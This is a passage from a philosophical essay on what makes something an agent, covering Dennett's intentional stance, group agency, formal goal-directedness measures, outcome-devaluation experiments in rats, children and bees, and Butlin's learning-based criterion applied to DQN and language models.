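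Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear to hear people say how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably in a cold place if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also learns to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, it becomes harder to use the device for anything except heating a room, and its belief-like states play a larger role in its behaviour. But Dennett sees no point at which it suddenly starts to represent the world. He places thermostats at the bottom of a scale with human beings near the top.

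The bee and the rat easily meet this criterion, since Dennett says the strategy works on mammals, birds, fish, insects and even clams. An infant meets it too, because a parent who knows the infant wants a toy can predict that she will reach for it from wherever she is sitting. So does a language-model agent, because a user who asks it for the cheapest train to Edinburgh can predict, without knowing any of its parameters, that it will compare fares.

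Dennett also reports that an electrician, explaining how to protect a water pump from lightning, said that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into a worse one. Dennett accepts that the intentional strategy works here "at least a little bit". Unless we say how well the strategy has to work, the criterion will count much more than thermostats as agents.

### The Martian physicists

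If agency depends on what is useful to an observer, the same thing could be an agent for one observer and not for another. Dennett admits that an engineer can understand a thermostat without talk of beliefs, and that for everyone else such talk is a useful shortcut. The philosopher Robert Nozick extended the point to people by imagining Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every movement on Wall Street from the positions of particles. We would be as simple to them as thermostats are to us, which raises the question of whether we would have any beliefs from their point of view.

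Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. They can predict the exact motions of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone when he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, using other motions or another tone of voice, with the same effect on the market. Someone who does not see what these ways have in common misses a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. Dennett says that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it would work is an objective fact.

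This is a good answer for human beings, but if an objective pattern is enough, it seems to apply to thermostats as well. They have a small pattern of this kind, since "too cold" and "too warm" describe devices with quite different mechanisms.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter requirement, the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and it is not credible that physiology would reveal anything common to all and only these behaviours. They are united by the animal's wanting food and doing what seems likely to provide it. An individual thermostat fails the condition because one simple mechanism covers everything it does. The condition therefore separates thermostats from agents, which Dennett declines to do. But it also makes agency depend on how simple a system's mechanism is. If biologists found a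 single circuit behind all of a worm's feeding, there would be one less reason to count the worm as an agent, even though its behaviour had not changed.

### Indispensable and redundant ascriptions

List uses a similar idea to argue that some groups are real agents. His argument has two premises:

1. We cannot make sense of the behaviour of certain organised collectives without ascribing agency to them.
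2. If we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for believing that it really has that property.

Many philosophers use the second premise to justify belief in gravity or electromagnetic fields. The first premise is partly empirical. Economists model firms as maximising profit, and political scientists modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players, but nobody explains anything by treating all the pedestrians who happen to be on a street as a single agent.

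For List, an agent is something that meets the three functionalist conditions, and successful interpretation is only evidence that it does. His view differs from interpretivism, which identifies agency with being interpretable as an agent. If the thermostat meets the three conditions, then on List's view it is an agent, even if we could explain it perfectly well without treating it as one. Indispensability therefore cannot exclude the thermostat, because it affects when we are entitled to believe that something is an agent without adding to the conditions for being one.

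Pettit distinguishes groups of this kind from groups to which we can ascribe agency but need not. Thomas Hobbes thought a crowd becomes one agent when its members authorise a single spokesman to decide for them. As Townsend (2013) explains in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Pettit calls this view "redundant realism". The group's attitudes are just the spokesman's attitudes, so once we have described the spokesman, we have nothing left to explain.

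List and Pettit hold that many real groups are different. Suppose three engineers will repair a bridge only if it is unsafe and the repair is affordable. Ann thinks both conditions are met. Bill thinks the bridge is unsafe but the repair too expensive. Carol thinks the repair is affordable but the bridge safe. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass two to one, and the committee orders a repair that two of its members oppose. The committee's judgment is therefore not that of any majority or spokesman.

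*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that it does not follow that we need the committee's own beliefs to explain what it does. List and Pettit infer that we cannot predict facts about group agents from facts about their members, but this inference is invalid. For example, anyone who knows the bridge committee's three ballots and its voting rule can work out the result exactly.

In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen goes further and argues that the group-level description can give the wrong prediction. Bill can see where the vote is heading, so if he cares more about the money than about the truth of each premise, he will vote that the bridge is safe. Then only Ann says it is unsafe, and the committee adopts a belief that two of its three members know to be unsupported. An observer who treats the committee as one rational agent with access to the engineers' evidence will wrongly expect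 a repair, a mistake that an observer who considers Bill's motives will avoid. Moen applies the predictive criterion rather than rejecting it, and concludes that the agents who meet it are mostly the members.

The second premise is also open to doubt. Traffic engineers get good predictions by treating a stream of cars as a fluid, but they don't conclude that it is one. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, asks whether group agency could be non-redundant in our explanations and still be a fiction. List's word "provisional" allows for this, but it makes the argument only as strong as our confidence that no rival explanation will work as well.

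### Agents against devices

Several computer scientists have tried to replace "useful" with a number. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set two kinds of description against each other. A device description is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent description specifies a goal, with the prediction that the system will mostly do what best achieves it. Each kind covers many candidates, so they average over all possible rules on one side and all possible goals on the other. They treat the two kinds as equally probable at the start and apply Bayes' rule:

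P(agent, given the behaviour) = P(behaviour, if agent) ÷ [P(behaviour, if agent) + P(behaviour, if device)]

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle can react only to its last move and to what is in the cell in front of it. There are 24 possible situations and four possible moves in each, so there are 4^24 possible rules, or more than 100 trillion. Treated as an agent, the triangle has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon, and it makes occasional mistakes.

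Suppose the triangle starts out facing right on an open floor, takes five steps right and then five steps up, and arrives at the red balloon. Under their formulas, this path has a probability of about 1 in 1,400 if the triangle is an agent and about 1 in 40,000 if it is a device. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 0.97. Most of the difference between the two path probabilities comes from the turn. The triangle faced right towards an empty cell six times. It carried on the first five times and turned upwards the sixth. The position of the balloon explains why it turned when it did, which a simple reactive rule cannot do.

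Orseau and colleagues also allow an agent to change its goal, as long as it does so rarely.

They apply the comparison informally to three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, contained a neural network that could choose good moves without searching ahead. Describing that network as a device takes an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So a fixed, purely reactive system can be an agent on this account, though it generally fails the causal test.

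The result depends on how one weighs simplicity. In the most general version, each extra bit in a description halves its initial probability. But a device's program may contain a planner and a goal, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a fixed number of extra bits to encode the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which puts such a device at a disadvantage. If agents are not similarly penalised for the time they spend planning, however, everything may look like an agent, so they propose a further penalty to correct for that. These adjustments could determine whether a borderline case, such as a thermostat, is classed as an agent or a device.

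### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a score for goal-directedness instead of a probability. A system's score for a goal is how much better than chance we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal. A utility function U represents the goal by assigning a number to each outcome.

An agent may be more or less competent, so they do not assume perfect behaviour. For each level of success that is possible, they take the most random policy that achieves that level. Such a policy has maximum entropy, which means that it makes no assumptions beyond the level of success. They then choose whichever of these policies predicts the system best:

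MEG(π, U) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | o) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, and m ranges over the maximum entropy policies for U. m(d | o) is the probability of action d after observation o under m, and n is the number of actions available. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behavior. The score is the average log-probability of the system's actions under the best goal-based prediction, minus their log-probability under random guessing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

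In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and can go to either side. Suppose it goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The best prediction is a policy that also does so with probability 0.8:

- goal-based prediction: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50
- random guessing: log 0.5 = −0.69
- score: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats

A perfect mouse is completely predictable, so the first line is log 1 = 0 and its score is 0.69.

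| Probability of going to the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.69 |

The table is symmetrical because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as unlikely to do so by accident as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the avoiding mouse a negative score instead.

The scores can be read as measures of evidence. After ten trials, the goal-based prediction typically fits the 0.8 mouse about seven times as well as random guessing does, and the perfect mouse 1,024 times as well. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for any goal the system cannot affect.

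A thermostat that always switches correctly between "on" and "off" also scores 0.69 per decision, the maximum for a choice between two options. The measure therefore cannot distinguish it from the perfect mouse on a single binary choice. It can do so only on larger decision problems, because the maximum for each decision is the logarithm of the number of options. A mouse that chooses between two ways at each of ten junctions can score up to 6.9.

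But ranking systems by score alone does not put them in a sensible order. A thermostat that makes ten switching decisions also scores 6.9 in total. A sunflower that always turned to the best of 360 directions would score log 360, or 5.9, for each decision, far more than a mouse scores at a fork. The measure was meant to show how strongly behaviour supports a particular goal, not how much of an agent something is, and two scores are comparable only if they come from similar problems.

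### An interpretation for every system

MacDermott and colleagues extend their measure to systems whose goals are unknown by trying a range of goals and keeping the one that fits best. The range has to be limited, because otherwise some goal will fit any behavior.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that any system that takes inputs and produces outputs in steps can be interpreted as having beliefs and goals. An interpretation is an imaginable environment, with a success event defined in it, in which the system's behaviour would give the best possible chance of success. This environment represents what the system believes and wants, and need not resemble the real one. For a system that behaves randomly, the interpretation may be trivial, for example when success does not depend on what the system does.

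For any deterministic system, there is an environment in which its actual behaviour is the only optimal one, because departing from it even once would permanently remove any chance of success. A stone at rest, for example, could be described as believing that if it moved at all, it could never succeed.

Requiring the beliefs to respond rationally to evidence does not exclude such cases. McGregor and colleagues show that, without limits on memory or computation, we can always choose beliefs that change by a version of Bayes' rule in which the system also assumes that it has not yet succeeded. In the mathematical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they say their work calls into question whether the approach proposed by Orseau and colleagues can, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents.

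The theorem refutes any criterion that counts a system as an agent whenever some set of goals and beliefs fits its behaviour, but it does not refute Dennett's, which requires that the goals and beliefs improve prediction. The stone's fear of moving fails that test, as the lectern's contentment does, because we have to know what the stone does before we can write down its beliefs. McGregor and colleagues accept this. They say that their framework cannot rank interpretations as better or more natural, and they suspect that a ranking will have to take account of a system's limited resources. Orseau and colleagues do offer a ranking, which penalizes each description for its length, but their verdicts then depend on choices about simplicity.

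### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that nothing is an agent in itself, but only relative to a frame of reference. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to them. In each case, they argue, an observer has to make an independent choice:

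- The boundary of a person who is using a stick may or may not include the stick.
- Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.
- Whether it has a goal depends on which goals count as meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
- A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, and is not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

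Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but they mention that one could use Dennett's criterion to select a frame by its predictive or explanatory power.

A realist can accept much of this. A train's speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but we don't decide how fast the train moves relative to the track. Similarly, once we have fixed the boundary and the variables, whether the system inside adapts may be a plain fact. This is close to Dennett's own position that we are free to choose a stance but don't decide whether it succeeds.

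The realist can also deny that the choices are all equally good. If the broken thermostat always produces 20 degrees, for example, turning its dial has no effect. It has no state that sets the goal separately from the rest of the mechanism, so it arguably fails the condition on motivational states, whatever we call its goal. We find this out by intervening on the device, and the result does not depend on anyone's interests. This reply is less convincing for borderline cases, such as how much a system has to change before it has adapted, and there the realist may have to admit that agency is vague.

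### Why many conclude that behaviour is not enough

Like Dennett's criterion, the formal measures look only at a system's inputs and outputs. That makes them vulnerable to Block's 1981 example of a machine that converses by using a lookup table, which stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation. We could predict the machine's replies very well by treating it as a witty conversationalist who wants to please, but hardly at all by memorising the table. It would get the same scores as a person who behaved the same way. If Block is right that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, the difference between it and the person must lie in how they produce their behaviour.

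Christopher Peacocke made the same point against Dennett in 1983. He imagined a human body with no brain, controlled by radio from a computer on Mars so that it behaves like an ordinary person. We can predict the body's behaviour from the intentional stance as well as we can anyone's, yet it seems to be only a marionette.

One interpretivist reply is that no such table could exist. The earlier twenty-turn example would need a table of 10^60 histories, but the Earth has only about 10^50 atoms, and two more turns would make the table a million times longer. Dennett calls this the problem of combinatorial explosion. Because the brain has solved it with a finite number of cells, he infers that the brain must use compact and endlessly extensible principles of representation. In the real world, then, richly predictable behaviour is excellent evidence of rich internal organisation.

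That is a good reason to trust behaviour as evidence, and it fits List's view well. But Block's argument requires only that the table be possible in principle. Even if every real system that behaves like a person has the right internal workings, those workings, rather than the behaviour, may be what makes it an agent.

Another reply is to limit what we may interpret. The philosopher Bruno Mölder argues that our everyday psychology already excludes some things, such as tables and bodies with empty heads. This excludes the marionette, as expected, but it seems to concede the main point, since we have to look inside the head to apply it. An interpretivist might do better to say that the agent is the body together with the computer on Mars. This is plausible for the marionette, because its computer works out what to do, but it does not help with the lookup table, where the only thing left to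 include is the people who wrote it.

The remaining option is to accept that the table is an agent. This is consistent, and no stranger than accepting that a thermostat has half a dozen beliefs. But then requiring predictive gain excludes neither a crowd of clerks who read replies from binders nor a copy of a brain run by a population of people.

### Two committees with the same members

Critics of interpretivism have a parallel argument about groups. In their example, a philosophy department fills its committees by drawing names from an urn, and the teaching committee and the public engagement committee end up with the same five people. They are still two committees with different duties, but whenever the five act in the outside world, both committees show the same behaviour. If the teaching committee decides to hide alarm clocks in the lecture rooms as a prank, an observer could not tell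 from the members' movements which committee intended it.

The interpretivist can answer that the committees differ in what they would do. If the head of department demanded an explanation, the teaching committee would admit what it had done. To block this answer, the critics suppose that each committee can dissolve itself or the other just by intending to. At a joint meeting, the members toss a coin. If it lands heads, each committee intends to dissolve itself, and if tails, each intends to dissolve the other. Either way, both vanish at once, so no later behaviour can reveal who intended what. Nobody could have found out beforehand either, because the coin had not landed. Yet the members know, since they were there. So the two outcomes differ in what the committees intended but not, it seems, in any behaviour that an outside interpreter could use.

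An interpretivist might count the meeting itself as behaviour. But conversations within a committee are roughly like neural activity in a person, and an interpretivist who lets them settle the matter has more or less become a functionalist. It seems better to say that there is no fact about which committee had which intention. The critics object that the members all remember the same result of the toss. But they remember how the coin landed and what their rule was, and it is not obvious that an intention that begins and ends in the same instant, and leads to the same result either way, is anything more than the coin toss and the rule.

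The committee case is therefore less persuasive than the lookup table. It is also narrower, because both committees are presumed to be agents and the only question is which one has a particular intention. A functionalist can distinguish the committees by the internal steps that led to each intention, but this does not establish which internal steps a system needs to be an agent at all.

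## Choosing means by their expected results

When List goes to the kitchen to make tea, he goes because he expects that this will get him tea. The three functionalist conditions don't require such an expectation, and a thermostat meets them even though nothing in it represents what will happen when its contact closes. A natural extra condition is means-end choice, which requires an agent to select an action because it represents that the action will bring about a result and because it values that result.

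Psychologists developed this condition to decide which animal behaviour should be explained by beliefs and desires. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate the standard they set in 1990, which requires experimental evidence that an action results from a belief about what the action causes, such as "pressing this lever gets me food", together with a desire for the food. Both are needed because a rat that doesn't want food would have no reason to press the lever, and a hungry rat would have no reason to choose pressing over other actions unless it believed that pressing brings food.

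The desire also explains why behaviour varies even in unchanged surroundings. *GOALIATH*, which presents a theory of action, illustrates this with Braitenberg's vehicles, imaginary robots whose sensors connect directly to their motors. The simpler vehicles should always react the same way to the same stimulus, but people clearly don't.

### The link test and the value test

Heyes and Dickinson's standard leads to two tests, one of the link between action and outcome and one of the outcome's value. If an animal presses a lever because it believes that pressing produces food, it should press less when pressing no longer affects whether it gets food. If it presses because it wants the food, it should press less when it no longer wants the food.

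For the link test, experimenters weaken the connection without taking the reward away. They measure the connection by a difference between two probabilities, which *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* defines as follows:

ΔP = P(outcome, given the action) − P(outcome, given no action)

Suppose a pellet follows half of a rat's presses and never arrives otherwise, so that ΔP is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The experimenter then adds free pellets until one is just as likely to arrive when the rat does nothing. A pellet still follows half of the presses, but ΔP is now 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the rat gains nothing by pressing. Rats do press less under these conditions.

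A thermostat fails the link test. Suppose the flat below becomes so warm that the room heats up from 19 degrees just as quickly with the boiler off as with it on. Even then, the thermostat will keep switching the boiler on, because it keeps no record of how the room responded before.

The value test is less straightforward, because turning the dial changes the thermostat's behaviour at once, much as a large meal changes a rat's. But the dial only moves a threshold, without using any information about what the contact does. If the contact switches on a cooler instead of a heater, turning the dial up only makes the room colder. By contrast, a rat that has learned to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar water will press less once it no longer wants pellets. If the experimenter had swapped the two rewards during training, the rat would pull the chain less instead, because it does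 less of whichever action it expects to produce pellets.

A slightly better controller can meet the condition if it records how the temperature changes after each output and then picks the output whose recorded result is closest to the setting. So the condition excludes ordinary thermostats, but a fairly simple machine can meet it.

The people with flags fail in the same way as the thermostat. The clerks with binders do not meet the condition either, because neither an expected result nor its value plays any part in how they find a page. They would still pass any behavioural version of the tests, but passing is only evidence that a system meets the condition. A faithful copy of a brain does meet it, as the copy argument implies.

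### Outcome devaluation in rats

Experimenters usually carry out the value test by outcome devaluation, which has three steps. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical version with two actions and two rewards:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution.
2. The experimenter makes one reward unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat pellets freely until it has had enough.
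3. The rat can press and pull again, but neither action now produces anything. The experimenter counts how often it does each.

The rat must get no pellets in the last step. If it did, it could press, taste one, dislike it and press less from then on, which would show only that unpleasant experiences weaken a response. Without pellets, the rat has never experienced a press followed by an unwanted pellet, so to press less, it has to combine what it learned about the lever with what it later learned about the pellets.

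Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported an early experiment of this kind in 1981. Their rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received a different food whatever they did. The experimenters then gave each rat an aversion to one of the two foods when it had no access to the lever. In the test, rats averse to the earned food pressed the lever significantly less than rats averse to the free food. Every rat had acquired an aversion to one of the foods, so illness or a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference.

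In 1982 Adams had some rats make 100 rewarded lever presses before he devalued the food, and others make 500. The rats with 100 presses then pressed less for the devalued food, but those with 500 pressed just as much as rats whose food was still attractive. Psychologists call such a response a habit. The usual explanation is that the sight of the lever now triggers the press directly, or that the rat relies on a stored value for pressing instead of predicting the result. Computer scientists call the use of stored values model-free control, as opposed to model-based control, which predicts results.

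This is a problem for applying the condition to whole systems. The rat with 500 rewarded presses is the same kind of animal as the rat with 100 and makes the same movement, so it would be absurd to say that the extra training had stopped it being an agent. People have habits too, such as driving towards the office on a Saturday when they meant to go to the shops. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found that long training made adults' responses insensitive to devaluation, although Sanne de Wit and colleagues later reported five failed experimental attempts to produce habits in people. The condition is therefore plausible only if it requires an agent to choose at least some of its actions as means. An action that fails the test is then a habit, but the animal that performs it may still be an agent.

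### Why a failed test can mislead

An animal may also fail the test because the experimenter changed the wrong thing. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes rats that had learned, while hungry, to earn pellets with one action and sugar solution with another. After a shift to thirst, they favoured the action for the solution only if they had first had a chance to drink it while thirsty. A rat without that chance would fail the test even though it knows which action produces the solution, because it has not yet learned that the solution is good for thirst.

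Heyes and Dickinson use the same example to admit that false negatives are likely. They were answering Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, who had objected that no single experiment can refute a hypothesis about an animal's beliefs and that the tests neglected the animal's evolutionary history. Heyes and Dickinson accept that no test is conclusive. But they think that people are too quick to explain things by beliefs and desires, even the turning of sunflowers, and that researchers therefore need some results that would count against such an explanation.

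One example is the behaviour of animals on an omission schedule, in which performing a response cancels the reward. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, a food bowl moved away from chicks when they approached and towards them when they retreated. The chicks kept approaching it. Allen and Bekoff suggested that the chicks might still believe approaching gets food, since they reached the bowl about 30 per cent of the time.

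Heyes and Dickinson reply with data from a pigeon that had learned to peck at a light because the light had always signalled food. The experimenters then withheld food on every trial in which the bird pecked. As the light stopped predicting food, the pecking died out. With the bird no longer pecking, food followed the light again, and the pecking came back. The bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If it had pecked in order to get food, receiving food without pecking should have discouraged the pecking, but it revived it.

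This is strong evidence that the pigeon did not choose to peck as a means to food. In its natural surroundings, pecking at signs of food usually produces food, so nobody could have told whether the pecking was a chosen means or a fixed reaction. This is why Heyes and Dickinson don't accept well-adapted behaviour as evidence of means-end choice. Evolution can make a fixed reaction look rational as long as conditions stay normal.

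### Children between one and four

Young children are a harder case for the condition because some of them fail the value test. In 2008, Klossek, Russell and Dickinson gave the test to three groups of children, aged 16 to 27 months, 27 to 37 months and 37 to 48 months. The children moved pictures on a touch screen to play clips from two cartoons. The experimenters then showed clips from one cartoon repeatedly, until the children were presumably tired of it, and tested them with pictures that no longer played clips. The two older groups preferred the picture that had played the other cartoon, but the youngest group did not. When the pictures still played clips, however, children as young as 18 months chose the other cartoon, so the repetition had changed what they wanted to watch.

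Ben Kenward and colleagues reached a similar result in 2009 by making an outcome more attractive. They taught children of 14, 19 and 24 months to get an object out of a box by pressing a button, and then raised the object's value for some of them. When the object was out of reach again, the 24-month-olds who now valued it more were more likely to press the button than others of their age. At 14 and 19 months, the change in value made no difference to this. In their 2019 review, *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues take both experiments to show that children under two do not yet choose an action by the value of its outcome.

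Kenward and colleagues were more cautious about the reason. The younger children might not have learned exactly what the button did, might not have come to want the object more, or might have had both the belief and the desire without combining them. Only a lasting inability to combine them would show that the children lack means-end choice.

A later experiment with 42 children aged three and four gives a further reason for caution. All of them learned that one butterfly on a touch screen played one cartoon and a second butterfly played another. Half the children always saw both butterflies and could choose, while the other half saw only one at a time. Each group watched about ten clips of each cartoon, then fifteen showings of clips from just one. In the test, the children who had been able to choose strongly preferred the butterfly for the cartoon they had seen less, while the others touched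 both butterflies about equally.

These two groups of children had different training but were almost the same age, averaging 44 and 43 months, so it would be unreasonable to conclude that half of them could not choose an action for its result. Rats show the same effect: when they can choose between two actions that produce different foods, their choices stay sensitive to the foods' value even after long training. We can therefore infer from one failed devaluation test how someone produced a particular response, but not what else she can do.

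### Infants who pull cloths

Infants under one year do things that look very much like choosing a means to an end. According to *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?*, when a bright ball is on the end of a dull handle, 6-month-olds point at the ball and ignore the handle, but most 8- and 10-month-olds immediately grasp the handle while looking at the ball.

In *The stage-IV infant's solution of problems requiring the use of supports* (1984), Peter Willatts placed toys out of infants' reach on supports they could pull. Nine-month-olds chose the support that would bring them a new toy over the one that would bring a familiar toy. They ignored a support if the toy was not on it. Six-month-olds chose at random. The nine-month-olds' behaviour thus depended on both the value of the toy and whether pulling the support would bring it.

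A sceptic can reply that the toy was visible. An infant may have learned to pull whatever an attractive toy rests on, so that seeing a new toy on a cloth triggers the pull, just as seeing a lever triggers pressing in an overtrained rat. In the devaluation test, the lever or butterfly does not change, so the subject has to rely on a memory of what it produces.

Studies with a rake partly support the sceptic. Fagard, Rat-Fischer and O'Regan (2014), in *The emergence of use of a rake-like tool*, followed five infants from the age of 12 months over 389 trials. When the toy was attached to the rake, the infants pulled it in every time. When it lay inside the head of the rake, they sometimes succeeded, but the researchers counted many of these successes as ambiguous because any pull would have brought the toy along. When there was a gap between toy and rake, the infants tended to point at the toy,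 chew the rake or push the toy about. One infant mastered the rake at 16 months, three at 18 months and one at 20 months.

However, a rake is hard to use, and the infants may have been able to choose means but lacked the skill or understanding needed to hook a toy. Other evidence comes from infants who could not see the toy. Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000) cite work in which 7-month-olds learned to pull a cloth to get a hidden toy, or to push a button that dropped a shelf and brought the toy within reach. By 8 months, infants pull the cloth for a hidden toy without training. Jacquey and colleagues add that 10-month-olds who have learned that a button plays a video expect the video when they press it.

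Infants under one therefore seem to represent at least some results of their actions. There is no evidence that, when the result of a learned action is absent, they would drop the action as soon as that result lost its value, but this may be due more to the available methods than to infants' abilities. *The image-scratch paradigm* points out that the pulling tasks used to study goal evaluation in toddlers do not suit infants under 18 months, whose movements are too immature. It suggests a task in which infants use their gaze instead.

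On balance, the condition does not exclude nine-month-olds. It is less clear whether it excludes younger infants. The experiments with mobiles suggest that three-month-olds are somewhat sensitive to the link between action and outcome, but there is little sign that they weigh the outcome's value. A defender of the condition could say that agency develops gradually over the first year. Anyone who is sure that three-month-olds are already agents has a reason to think the condition too strict.

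### Bumblebees and balls

Some of the best evidence in insects comes from a 2017 experiment by Olli Loukola and colleagues. Bumblebees had to roll a small ball to the centre of a platform to get sugar water, which no bee needs to do in nature. Bees that had first watched another bee do it succeeded in about 99 per cent of later trials. The success rate was about 78 per cent for bees that had seen the ball moved by a hidden magnet, and about 34 per cent for bees that had seen only a ball already at the centre with the reward.

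The bees did more than copy what they had seen. The demonstrators had always moved the farthest of three balls, because the experimenters had fixed the other two in place. When all three balls could move, the observers usually took the nearest one, even when it was black instead of yellow. One would expect this if they represented the result, a ball at the centre, and chose an easy way to achieve it.

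A simpler explanation is that watching made balls attractive and the bees went to the first one they met. They would still have had to roll it to the right place, and the magnet group did so fairly well without having seen a bee push a ball. However, the experimenters did not test whether the bees would leave the balls alone if the sugar water became unattractive, so the evidence mainly concerns what the bees knew about the action and its result. It makes means-end choice in bees plausible, but it is weaker than the evidence from the rat experiments, which come close to establishing such choice in rats.

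### Learning from consequences

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for a similar condition to distinguish agents from other machine-learning systems. He starts from Fred Dretske's view that an agent's responses must come from learning, and objects that this counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned to answer "panda" when it was in an internal state that correlated with pandas, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

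AlexNet was trained by supervised learning. After each image it received the correct label, and the training process adjusted the network to make that label more likely next time. The network's answers did not affect which image came next. In reinforcement learning, a system receives only a numerical reward, and its outputs affect its next inputs. Butlin's example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. A move may add nothing to the score immediately and still be necessary for a high score later.

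DQN learns the worth of such moves through a method called Q-learning. It stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves this value in the direction of an error:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose a program can take 1 point and end the game, or go through a door for 0 points and then press a switch for 10. All stored values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update moves a value halfway towards its target. On the first trip, the door's value stays at 0 because going through it earns nothing, but the switch's value rises to 5. On the second trip, the error for the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its value rises to 2.25. The program now ranks the door above taking the 1 point, because the door leads to the switch.

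Butlin calls choosing means by their expected results "sensitivity to instrumental value". On his account, a system is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively through a process that includes learning and that uses information about how outputs affect later inputs to promote a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode. DQN meets this definition, but AlexNet does not, and neither does an ordinary thermostat, because it doesn't learn.

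He says that he is not drawing the psychologists' distinction between goal-directed and habitual behaviour, and a system can meet either condition without the other. If the switch stopped producing rewards, DQN could not work out that the door had become worthless. It would have to repeat the trip several times while the stored values fell. In this it resembles a rat with 500 rewarded presses. A program that plans with a model supplied by its programmer is the opposite case, since it predicts the results of its actions but has not learned to do so.

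| System | Chooses by predicting results | Meets Butlin's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | No | No |
| AlexNet | No | No |
| DQN | No | Yes |
| Planner with a supplied model | Yes | No |
| Planner that learns its own model | Yes | Yes |

Anyone drawn to the idea of means-end choice will find it hard to accept Butlin's exclusion of the planner, because the planner does exactly what that idea requires. He also excludes most programs that solve bandit problems, in which a system learns which of several levers gives the most reward but its choices do not change the situation it faces next. Yet a rat that has learned to prefer one lever to another because of the pellets it delivers is a standard example of an animal acting for a result.

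Butlin's treatment of copies is even more controversial. On his account, a second network trained by supervised learning to imitate DQN's recorded behaviour is not an agent, because its training was never sensitive to the effects of its outputs. DQN itself remains an agent even if engineers freeze it after training, because the right kind of learning still explains what it does. Kenton and colleagues generally deny agency to frozen policies, so the two accounts disagree about most trained systems in use. Butlin's account also implies that two networks with the same behaviour, and possibly the same parameters, can differ in whether they are agents.

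### Language models with two kinds of training

A language model first learns to predict the next word in existing text. Butlin considers this very similar to supervised learning, because the model receives the actual next word after each prediction and its predictions do not change the text it trains on. On his view, a model with only this training is therefore not an agent, even when it writes long passages in which each word becomes part of the input for the next.

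Companies then usually train the model further by reinforcement. In InstructGPT, an early case that Butlin mentions, the reward came from human judgments of the model's replies. Butlin does not work out what this implies for agency, which depends on what counts as one output. If the output is a whole reply that receives a single score, the model faces something like a bandit problem. If each word is an output, it changes the input for later words, and training can favour an opening sentence because it leads to a better reply. Training on long tasks is a clearer case, because a model rewarded only when its program finally runs can learn to read an error log first, although reading the log brings no reward in itself.

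Many current language-model agents therefore seem to meet Butlin's condition, at least for some of what they do. But he says a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning of the right kind explains more of its outputs, and it may be impossible to tell which kind of training explains a given output. A model that checks a file before deleting it may do so because checking led to rewards, or because the texts it learned from show careful people doing the same.

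The psychologists' condition avoids this problem because it concerns how the model chooses now. As with the altered "delete" command, a language-model agent can often change course when told that an action has a new effect, before it has experienced any consequences. It can often do the same when a user says she no longer wants the result. But because these agents take instructions in words, a sceptic may suspect that they respond to the instruction without representing what the action would cause.

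### A language model on a grid

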